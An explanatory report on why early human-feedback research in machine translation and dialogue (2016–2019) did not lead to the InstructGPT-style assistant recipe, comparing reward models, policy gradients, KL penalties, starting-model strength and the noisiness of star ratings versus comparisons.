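# Why Early Human-Feedback Research in Translation and Dialogue Did Not Produce the AI Assistant Recipe

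## Two lines of work on learning from human feedback before 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a text generator on people's judgements of its output, in addition to text for it to imitate. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT rely on it, and the version that spread is the one OpenAI published in March 2022 with its InstructGPT model. But from about 2016, researchers in machine translation and dialogue (conversational systems) were already training text generators on star ratings, clicks and conversations. A survey, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), reviews 22 articles from 2014 to 2019 that used human feedback on older kinds of model, including six on translation and six on dialogue. Some systems of that period already had a second model that predicted human judgements, and a learning algorithm that pushed the generator towards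 outputs with high predicted scores. Yet today's assistants descend from OpenAI's papers of 2019 to 2022 rather than from this earlier work.

### Basic terms

A text generator of this kind writes one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole output:

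$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j},\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) treat text generators as policies in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. For a translation system, $x$ is a source sentence and $y$ its translation. For a chatbot, $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ the reply. Developers start with a pretrained model rather than random numbers, because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. The pretrained model has already learnt to predict text or, in translation, to predict human reference translations.

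A reward is a number that measures how good an output was. For a translation, it might be a reader's star rating rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the question-answering chats in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), it was 1 if a teacher rewarded the bot's answer and 0 otherwise.

People can supply judgements in two forms. A rating is an absolute judgement of one output. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) reproduces a form that Facebook offered its users for giving a machine translation one to five stars. For *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues hired crowdworkers to score each of a chatbot's responses from 1 to 5. A comparison is a judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. For example, a bilingual reader picks the better of two English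 versions of a German sentence, or a paid reader ranks several replies to the same request. The literature also calls ratings cardinal feedback and comparisons ordinal feedback.

Bandit feedback is feedback on only the one output that the system showed. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trace the name to a gambler playing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), who learns what the chosen arm pays but nothing about the others. Similarly, a shopper who gives two stars to a translated product title does not reveal what a better title would have been, and a user who clicks thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply does not reveal what a better reply would have been. For a twenty-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, the learner can test only one of about $10^{94}$ possible translations.

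Learning from a single number is still possible with a policy gradient method. The simplest, REINFORCE, samples an output $y$, observes its reward $r$, and changes the parameters in the direction

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward so far. Outputs that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so.

Companies usually store a live system's inputs, outputs and user reactions in a log and train on it later, which is called offline learning, rather than updating the system after each click. A production system normally shows only its most likely output, so the log contains no feedback on alternatives. This is called deterministic logging. Much early research involved no users. Experimenters can instead simulate feedback by hiding a reference translation from the learner and giving it only a score for each output.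 The usual automatic score for translation is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with the reference. When people did take part, it matters whether they were users of a product or labellers, whom researchers pay and instruct to judge outputs.

### The assistant recipe

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a three-step method that they applied to OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3. In this report, "assistant recipe" means this method.

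In the first step, labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the pretrained model to imitate these demonstrations. This produces a supervised model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ (for "supervised fine-tuning").

In the second step the model produces several answers to the same prompt and labellers rank them. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. On these the developers train a reward model (translation papers call it a reward estimator), which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to any output, including outputs that no labeller has read. Training assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

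$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 per cent chance. This way of converting scores into probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The developers adjust the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

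The third step needs no labellers. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes answers to fresh prompts and receives scores from the reward model, while a policy gradient method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts it. What PPO maximises, leaving aside an optional extra term that mixes in ordinary text prediction to protect older skills, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

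The policy answers a prompt drawn from the collection $D$, and the reward model scores the reply. A penalty for moving away from the supervised model is then subtracted from the score. This penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the supervised model. It is called a KL penalty because the average of that logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the supervised model would write a certain reply once in a thousand attempts and the policy now writes it once in ten, the ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and the penalty is $4.6\beta$.

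The charge has two purposes, according to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained, since its scores for anything else deserve little trust. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still prints the objective in essentially this form, with the warning that a policy which maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The objective also has an exact solution:

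$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is therefore the supervised model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. An output that the supervised model never produces still has zero probability, no matter how high its reward, and one that it produces very rarely needs a very high reward to become common.

Ouyang and colleagues call the third step a "bandit environment", in which each episode has one prompt, one response and one reward. Sokolov and colleagues posed the same problem for translation six years earlier. In InstructGPT, however, a reward model supplies the reward, so the developers can score as many new outputs from the policy as their computing time allows. They can also alternate the second and third steps, having labellers compare the latest policy's outputs and then retraining the reward model, although most of the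 comparisons used for InstructGPT came from supervised models.

### A timeline, 2016 to 2022

The translation line began at Heidelberg University in January 2016 with simulated feedback. Sokolov and colleagues took a system trained on proceedings of the European Parliament and had it re-rank its own candidate translations of news commentary. The only feedback was the BLEU score of one sampled candidate at a time. This "bandit feedback" raised the system's score from 0.258 to 0.271, a little under half the gap to the 0.285 reached by a system trained on news commentary. In 2017, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* extended the problem to neural networks, again without real users. In April 2018, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used feedback from real users, logged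 by the shopping site eBay. Training on five-star ratings yielded no significant gain, but training on users' behaviour in a search task did. In May 2018, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) added a learned reward model, trained on judgements of 800 translations and combined with REINFORCE.

Dialogue researchers worked with real people sooner. In November 2016 Li and colleagues, at Facebook, trained a bot to answer questions about films from teachers' rewards and written comments. In a simulator they updated the bot after each batch of answers and sent it back for more feedback. They also ran experiments with human teachers recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The bot chose its answers from a list of candidates. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching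 and Feedback* (2018) trained systems that complete a task for the user, in the order that InstructGPT later followed, first by imitating human teachers and then with REINFORCE on a reward that users gave at the end of the conversation. In January 2019 Hancock and colleagues described a chatbot that predicted from the user's messages how satisfied the user was. If the prediction was low, the chatbot asked what it should have said, and the answer became training data for ordinary supervised learning. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) put a KL penalty on a chatbot that learnt from a fixed batch of 14,232 exchanges. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, October 2020) used about 45,000.

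OpenAI's line of work began with Atari games and simulated robots. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017), a joint project with DeepMind, contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a program playing a game or steering a robot, and chose the better clip. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and trained the program to score well on it, while the contractors continued to compare new clips. They judged less than 1 per cent of the program's behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations and outperformed imitation alone in seven of nine games. In September 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues) applied the method to text, using the language model GPT-2 and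 a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, credits that paper with formalising many of the field's standard terms. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, in successive batches, and trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on that one task. InstructGPT followed in March 2022, using prompts from OpenAI's customers for tasks that ranged from brainstorming to classification.

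### Which ingredients each line had

| Ingredient | Translation | Dialogue | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Yes, trained on reference translations | Yes, trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations | Yes, from 2019 (GPT-2, then GPT-3) |
| Human judgements | From 2018; simulated before that | From 2016 | From 2017 |
| Reward model | 2018 | In part: a satisfaction predictor (2019), which did not serve as a reward | 2017 |
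| Reinforcement learning | 2016 | 2016 | 2017 |
| KL penalty | No | 2019 | 2019 |
| Fresh judgements on new outputs | Only simulated | In part: mainly in a simulator (2016) | 2017 |
| Many tasks in one model | No | No | 2022 |

The table makes the two older lines look somewhat more complete than they were, because each column combines several systems. Li and colleagues collected new feedback as their bot changed but did not use a KL penalty. The chatbots that did use one learnt from a fixed batch, and their rewards were hand-designed formulas, such as the amount of positive sentiment in a user's reply. The single system closest to the assistant recipe was Kreutzer and colleagues' translation model with 800 judged outputs, which combined a pretrained model, human judgements, a reward model and reinforcement learning. They also saw the danger that the KL penalty addresses, and made their model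 sample conservatively so that it stayed where the reward model was reliable. They lacked fresh judgements and a range of tasks, though by this count OpenAI also lacked the range of tasks until 2022.

Ignorance of the idea therefore explains very little. The groups also read one another's work. In 2018 the Heidelberg researchers took their formula for learning from comparisons from Christiano and colleagues, and a year later Ziegler and colleagues took their KL penalty from Jaques's work. Ouyang and colleagues name both the translation and the dialogue papers as influences on the summarisation research that InstructGPT grew out of. The difference, if there was one, lay in the quality of the ingredients, in how people combined them, or in what they hoped to build. For instance, "Pretrained model" gets a "yes" in all three columns, although the term covers both a recurrent network trained on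 a few million sentence pairs and GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters.

### Six explanations

Six accounts of what held the earlier work back deserve a hearing.

- The starting models were too weak, so that good outputs turned up too rarely for feedback to pick them out and reinforce them.
- Star ratings were too noisy to learn from, and the switch to comparisons solved the problem.
- Logs were the wrong thing to learn from, because a fixed record of old outputs cannot correct a policy that has moved on to new ones.
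- Users made untrustworthy teachers, as Microsoft found in 2016 when people taught its chatbot Tay to post abuse, and companies hesitated to train on what the public typed or clicked.
- Universities did not have the money for large-scale labelling or the computers for large models.
- Researchers in translation and dialogue aimed at better automatic scores on single tasks, and a general assistant was not something they were trying to make.

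These explanations can all be true together, since a poor university group could have trained a weak model on noisy logs to get a higher BLEU score, but they lead to different predictions. If weak models were the problem, the old algorithms should work on a strong model, even with star ratings. If noise was the problem, replacing ratings with comparisons should be enough to fix a failing experiment. If the problem was learning from logs, offline methods should still do worse than methods that use fresh judgements, even when the model is large. If it was untrustworthy users, public feedback should still do damage after 2022. Scarcity doesn't easily explain the case of Facebook, where Li, Hancock and their colleagues did much of their dialogue research, because Facebook had plenty of money and computers. The focus on metrics and single tasks explains that case better, since a rich laboratory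 can also choose a narrow goal.

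## The view that the starting models were too weak

On this view, the learning methods of 2016 to 2019 were adequate, but the starting models were too weak. A policy gradient method learns only from outputs the model produces. If a translation system or chatbot rarely produces a good output, people rarely get to reward one, and collecting more feedback of the same kind helps little. GPT-3, the argument goes, wrote decent answers often enough for feedback to reinforce them. The clearest early statement of the problem is in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019), which concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to improve a translation system only where the system was already nearly right.

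### What a policy gradient can reinforce

The aim of training is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible output. But the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the whole sum is an average over outputs that the model samples:

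$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

REINFORCE estimates this average from $k$ samples and moves the parameters accordingly:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(r(x,y_i) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $b$ is again the baseline.

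The difficulty is easiest to see in a model that picks a single token and has one adjustable score $\theta_i$ for each token in its vocabulary. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, and the average reward is $\bar r$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

A token's score therefore rises in proportion to its current probability. If two tokens are equally good but one has a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.001, the first token's score rises 300 times as fast.

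That is the average case, and in any one batch the rare token will probably not appear. The chance of drawing an output of probability $p$ at least once in $k$ samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. With five samples, an output of probability 0.001 appears about 0.5 per cent of the time and an output of probability 0.3 about 83 per cent of the time. The first output would take 1,000 samples on average to appear once. A computer can easily score that many, but human raters would have to make more judgements than the 800 rated translations used for the Heidelberg reward model of 2018.

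The contrast between weaker and stronger starting models is greater for long outputs. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.7 produces a particular 20-token sentence 0.08 per cent of the time. With a probability of 0.9 per token, it produces the sentence 12 per cent of the time, and a set of five samples includes it almost half the time. Real tasks are easier than this, because most sentences have several acceptable translations and BLEU gives credit for partly correct ones. But a moderate improvement in next-token prediction can still make good outputs fairly common where they had almost never appeared, so a better pretrained model might suddenly change the prospects of feedback learning.

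### The experiments of Choshen and colleagues

To see how slow the process is, Choshen and colleagues simulated a model that picks one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. They took its starting probabilities from a real German–English translation system, at 1,000 points in its output. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. The rewards had no noise, and the learning rate was about a thousand times the usual one, because lower rates produced no improvement.

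In the simulation, the correct token became the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed in a million steps, which is roughly the length of a real training run by the paper's estimate. The real system ranked the reference token first in about two thirds of cases, and fourth or lower in about half of the rest. If the simulation is a fair guide, training could have corrected at most half of the system's errors.

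They then trained the full translation system with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72. A constant reward contains no information about which translations are better, so something else must have produced the gain.

Their proposed explanation is "peakiness", the concentration of probability on a few tokens. If a token has probability 0.9 and the reward is always 1, the token's score rises by 0.1 times the learning rate when the model samples it and falls by 0.9 times the learning rate when the model samples anything else. These changes balance on average, but nine updates in ten are rises, and with only a handful of samples in each context, a fall may never occur. The likely token therefore tends to become more likely. In the real system, the average entropy,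 which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. A more concentrated distribution can raise BLEU slightly without the model learning anything about quality.

This is good evidence against crediting the reward for that particular gain of 0.4 points, but weaker evidence about starting models. The sentences used for reinforcement learning came from the same German–English collection on which the researchers had already trained the system, so it had little left to learn from the reward. In the simulation, the average update favours the correct token whatever its rank, because no other token earns a higher reward. The problem was that the probabilities became concentrated within a few hundred steps, and a model in that state rarely samples anything new. Better exploration might have prevented this, and Choshen and colleagues themselves recommended exploration methods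 from other areas of reinforcement learning.

### The reply of 2021

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) tested whether peakiness was the full explanation. If it was, learning from feedback would have had poor prospects in translation, since a model would keep its preferences from pretraining whatever people told it afterwards. Julia Kreutzer had led the Heidelberg experiments with human ratings.

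They again translated from German to English, but compared two starting systems. They trained the first on about 160,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT14, the collection of transcribed talks they later tested on. They trained the second on 3.9 million pairs from a different collection, so it had to adapt to a new domain. The reward for both was BLEU against the reference translations of the IWSLT14 training sentences, which only the first system had already learnt from. The scores below are BLEU on held-out talks.

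| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Best policy gradient variant | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the references | – | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward produced no improvement, although it made the system's probabilities peakier than any informative reward did. Policy gradient gained up to 4.5 points, closing half of the gap to supervised training. Minimum risk training, which scores several samples of each sentence against one another, gained 6.7 points and closed three quarters of the gap. Neither method showed the system any reference translations. When the domain stayed the same, no method gained much more than half a point, which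 fits the small improvement that Choshen and colleagues had measured on data their system had already been trained on.

The two papers also report conflicting results on subtracting a baseline from the reward. Choshen and colleagues found that their translation system stopped learning when they subtracted a constant to make the average reward zero. They took this as a further sign that the reward was not responsible for the gain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that subtracting a running average added almost two points in the new domain. Without it, every update pushed the model towards whatever it had sampled, whether it was good or bad.

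The system with the largest gains was also tiny, which counts against the weak-model view. Its internal vectors had 128 components, compared with 512 in the system of Choshen and colleagues. The smaller model gained more because the feedback contained information it had not already learned.

However, Kiegeland and Kreutzer also accept part of the argument. They write that all their methods would fail if training started from scratch, because a randomly initialised model never samples a translation that earns a reward. In the new domain, their system scored 23.82 at a sampling temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens, but only 21.58 at 1.2, which spreads the samples more widely. Wider sampling apparently produced mostly worse translations on unfamiliar material.

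By 2021, both sides agreed that a starting model can be too weak to learn from feedback, but they disagreed about whether ordinary translation systems were too weak. Neither experiment could show how much a better starting model would have helped with learning from human feedback, because a computer supplied all the rewards and neither varied the starting model's quality while keeping everything else fixed.

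### Gains from feedback at different model sizes

Later researchers varied the model, mostly by changing its size. How good a model is after feedback training should be measured separately from how much the training improved it, because a larger model can easily end up better than a smaller one while improving less.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of this view in translation. It used three sizes of NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, with 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. Each model generated eight translations of a sentence and was then trained on the one that scored highest under a reward model, which had been trained on human quality assessments. This method is simpler than a policy gradient but has the same limitation, because the reward model can only score translations that the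 system has produced. Larger models gained more. A fourth model, which had the 600-million-parameter design but was trained from random starting values on 80 million sentence pairs, gained nothing from feedback.

That result supports the weak-model view only partly. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average gain of 8.2 points on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, came entirely from the two directions into English. German to English rose from 52.5 to 71.8 and Chinese to English from 48.4 to 62.9, while both directions out of English fell slightly. Feedback helped where the supervised system was oddly poor. This pattern fits the suggestion by He and colleagues that pretraining gives a model potential which feedback then brings out. But if the supervised systems at the three sizes had such weaknesses to different degrees, size alone doesn't explain the trend. Broad pretraining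 also can't be strictly necessary, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer got their gains from a system trained on a twentieth as many sentence pairs and no other data.

OpenAI's results show that a model didn't need to be as large as GPT-3 to benefit from training on human feedback. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43 per cent. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65 per cent even after a correction for the greater length of its summaries. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes tested, and preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times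 larger. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, was about as big as that small InstructGPT. But neither group tested a model with fewer than 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the earlier translation and dialogue systems were smaller than that.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on standard benchmarks before and after feedback training. The small models' scores fell severely. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they had to answer without worked examples and held steady when they had examples. In a footnote, the researchers warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A university group that tried the assistant recipe on an affordable model in 2019 might have seen its benchmark scores drop and given up.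 However, the benchmarks measure general knowledge and comprehension, and a model can score lower on them while giving answers that people like better.

Among models that are already capable, however, larger ones have tended to gain less from this kind of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The larger policy started with a higher score but improved less. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, kept a 32-billion-parameter reward model fixed and increased the policy from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The average gain on mathematics, programming and science questions fell from 4.4 to 1.9 per cent.

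These two results only slightly weaken the view, because even the smallest policy in either study was already fairly capable. A better model makes fewer mistakes for feedback to correct, and a fixed reward model may provide little useful signal to a much larger policy. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limited the gains. Taken with the results from smaller models, the most likely pattern is that feedback helps a very weak model little, a middling one most, and a very strong one less. But no single study covers that whole range, and the studies differ in task, source of feedback and measure of success.

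### Size or preparation

Parameter count may be the wrong measure of a starting model's weakness. The best evidence comes from recent work on mathematical reasoning, where a program checks the final answer instead of a person. This isolates the effect of the starting model, but it can't show how well a model learns from noisy or inconsistent human feedback.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to each copy. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, this raised the share of grade-school problems it solved at the first attempt from about 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. The method was unreliable that early, and some runs on copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens produced no improvement.

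On harder, competition-style problems, they compared two ways of strengthening the starting model. Quadrupling the number of parameters made the model better both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the original small model's pretraining made that gain much larger. The share of problems that the starting model solved at least once in $k$ attempts was a useful predictor of the final result. The expected share is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over the problems, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt.

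*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers similar evidence. Across 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, the amount of pretraining data largely determined how fast reinforcement learning improved a model, and size helped only a little. Size mattered more in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which studies programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks. When the only reward was for completing the task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters struggled in the early stages, while one with 7 billion learnt quickly. As with the 20-token sentence, the model must get many steps right before it receives any reward.

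A model is therefore too weak to learn well from feedback when it rarely samples good outputs for the task. The translation systems of 2018 were fairly strong by that standard, because their developers had trained them only on translation.

A recent experiment supports this. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained the two smaller NLLB-200 models with GRPO, a close relative of REINFORCE that samples a group of outputs and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The rewards came from two automatic quality scorers, one trained on professional translators' judgements. With about 1,000 English sentences and a single graphics processor, both models improved on all 13 target languages. The larger model gained more on only seven of them, so size did not have a strong effect.

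Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report that languages with the weakest starting scores gained most, but in their figures the languages with higher starting scores mostly gained more. Excluding Traditional Chinese, which the starting model confused with Simplified Chinese, the correlation between starting score and gain is 0.67 across 12 languages. This would support the weak-model view, but scores in different languages and scripts are hard to compare, and 12 is a small sample. Many of the gains were also slight. In a blind test on four languages, readers preferred the new translations into Traditional Chinese by 68 per cent to 8, but showed no significant preference in the other three.

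Stronger models have not removed the problem of peakiness either. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports that reinforcement learning after supervised training ran into low entropy and vanishing gradients. If a model writes nearly the same translation every time, all its samples earn nearly the same reward, and the model learns little from comparing them. Supervised training can thus leave a good model almost as hard to improve as a poor one until the algorithm is adjusted.

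### Would the old methods have worked on a better model?

The old translation systems were probably good enough. Kiegeland and Kreutzer obtained large gains from a small model of this kind when the reward was informative and the domain was new. In the 2018 eBay experiments, training on search behaviour brought a significant gain, but training on star ratings did not. A starting model too weak to improve should have failed with both. A stronger model might have made better use of the star ratings, but the difference between the two results can be explained without assuming that the starting model was too weak.

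The case is much stronger for a general assistant. A translation system has practically no chance of answering a request for career advice with a useful list of ideas, and star ratings cannot reinforce a list that never appears. A better optimiser would not have helped, because the best possible policy under the assistant recipe's own objective only reweights what the supervised model already produces. Chatbots trained on film dialogue and Reddit threads had a broader range of responses than translation systems, but their training data contained few examples of anyone carrying out an instruction.

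OpenAI's model could already produce good answers before the company used any comparisons. Pretraining on a broad range of text helped, and training on labellers' demonstrations helped more. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt higher, the model trained on demonstrations higher still, and the model trained with reinforcement learning highest. The first two of those three improvements involved no reward, so some of what people credit to human feedback was already present in the model before reinforcement learning began.

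None of the studies above kept the 2018 method, REINFORCE with a reward model trained on 800 judged translations, and changed only the starting model. They used newer algorithms, far more judgements, or automatic rewards, so their results can't separate the model's contribution from the rest. OpenAI's first attempt with text hints that a better model was not enough. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, a much broader model than any translation system, and collected fresh human comparisons as it learnt. Stiennon and colleagues report that the resulting summariser mostly copied passages from the original text and that the labellers liked this, although they often disagreed with the researchers about what made a good summary. In their own project, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, but they also trained the labellers in detail and kept checking their judgements.

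## The view that ratings were too noisy and comparisons solved the problem

A simpler explanation for the failure of eBay's star ratings than a weak starting model is that the ratings were too noisy. People who score one output at a time use the scale in different ways and with little care, so their scores may reflect the raters more than the outputs. Comparisons remove the scale, and on this view OpenAI got the clean signal that translation researchers had lacked by asking people which of several outputs was best.

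### The case for comparisons

Suppose a rater gives an output of quality $q$ the score

$$s = a + b\,q + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the rater's leniency, $b$ is a positive number for how much of the scale the rater uses, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Two raters with different values of $a$ and $b$ will score the same output differently even if neither makes an error. When one rater judges two outputs side by side, $a$ cancels out of the difference between them, and $b$ cannot change which is better.

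A rater's scale can also shift. According to *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), people who rate items without a reference tend to judge them against the items they have already rated. A mediocre translation might earn four stars after a run of terrible ones and two stars after a run of good ones. Raters who compare the same pair of translations at least judge each one against the same alternative.

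OpenAI's researchers reported these difficulties from experience. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when making comparisons than when giving absolute scores, especially when judging simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues mention in a footnote that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number. Both are short remarks about early trials, with no agreement figures for the two formats.

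Christiano and colleagues ran a controlled test of comparisons against scores, using a program that knew every clip's true score in place of human raters. They trained one reward model on which of two clips scored higher, and another on the scores themselves. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the robots' rewards varied so much in size that the raw numbers were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. A five-star scale also has a small fixed range, so the advantage with robots may not carry over to translation. In synthetic tests, Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons "almost as useful" as numbers. Since a single comparison contains less information than an accurate score, the case for comparisons depends on people giving them more reliably than scores.

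### What went wrong with eBay's star ratings

The eBay study is the best evidence that ratings can be too noisy to use. Spanish-speaking customers saw product titles machine-translated from English. If they moved the mouse over a title, the page showed the English original and invited them to rate the translation out of five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles this way and averaged the ratings for each title. Half of the titles averaged five stars.

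Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). For example, customers gave one star to the title of a packet of bean seeds, and the annotators gave it 4.66. Three other annotators looked at 2,000 customer ratings and said whether they agreed with each. By majority vote, they agreed with 42 per cent, mostly the high ones.

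The experts also disagreed with one another, even with written definitions of every star level. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure can understate agreement on rating scales because it treats four stars against five as just as large a disagreement as one against five. Many of the titles were also strings of keywords rather than sentences, and it is hard to say what a good translation of such a string would be.

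Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation system on the log, raising the probability of each logged translation according to its star rating. The system had not previously been trained on product titles. As a control, they repeated the training after shuffling the ratings among the translations. They also ran a simulation that replaced the star ratings with BLEU scores against reference translations.

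| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Star ratings | 28.19 |
| Star ratings, shuffled | 28.19 |
| Simulated ratings | 30.19 |
| Simulated ratings, shuffled | 28.20 |

Customers' real star ratings worked exactly as well as random ones. Simulated ratings worked, but not when shuffled, so the algorithm and the starting system could learn from this kind of log if the ratings were informative. The simulation also differed in that the starting system produced the translations in its log, whereas eBay's production system produced the ones customers rated. A reward model did no better with the real stars. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with customers' ratings, compared with 0.88 when it learnt to predict simulated ones.

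In its successful experiment with search behaviour, the study used 164,065 titles that customers had clicked after typing a query in Spanish. The researchers rewarded each word of a translation that also appeared in the query, assuming that customers searched in their own natural words. BLEU rose six points to 34.52. But when the researchers ignored the queries and treated every clicked translation as a reference to learn from, BLEU rose to 34.39. Doing the same with the rated translations, ignoring the stars, gave 34.47. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from exposure to the production system's product titles and did not require any feedback.

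The queries had a clearer effect on vocabulary. The share of words in the translated titles that matched the query rose from 46 per cent with the starting system to 63 per cent after training on clicked titles alone, and to 68 per cent with the query reward. The system learnt, for example, to call a drill a "taladro", as Spanish shoppers do, rather than a "perforadora".

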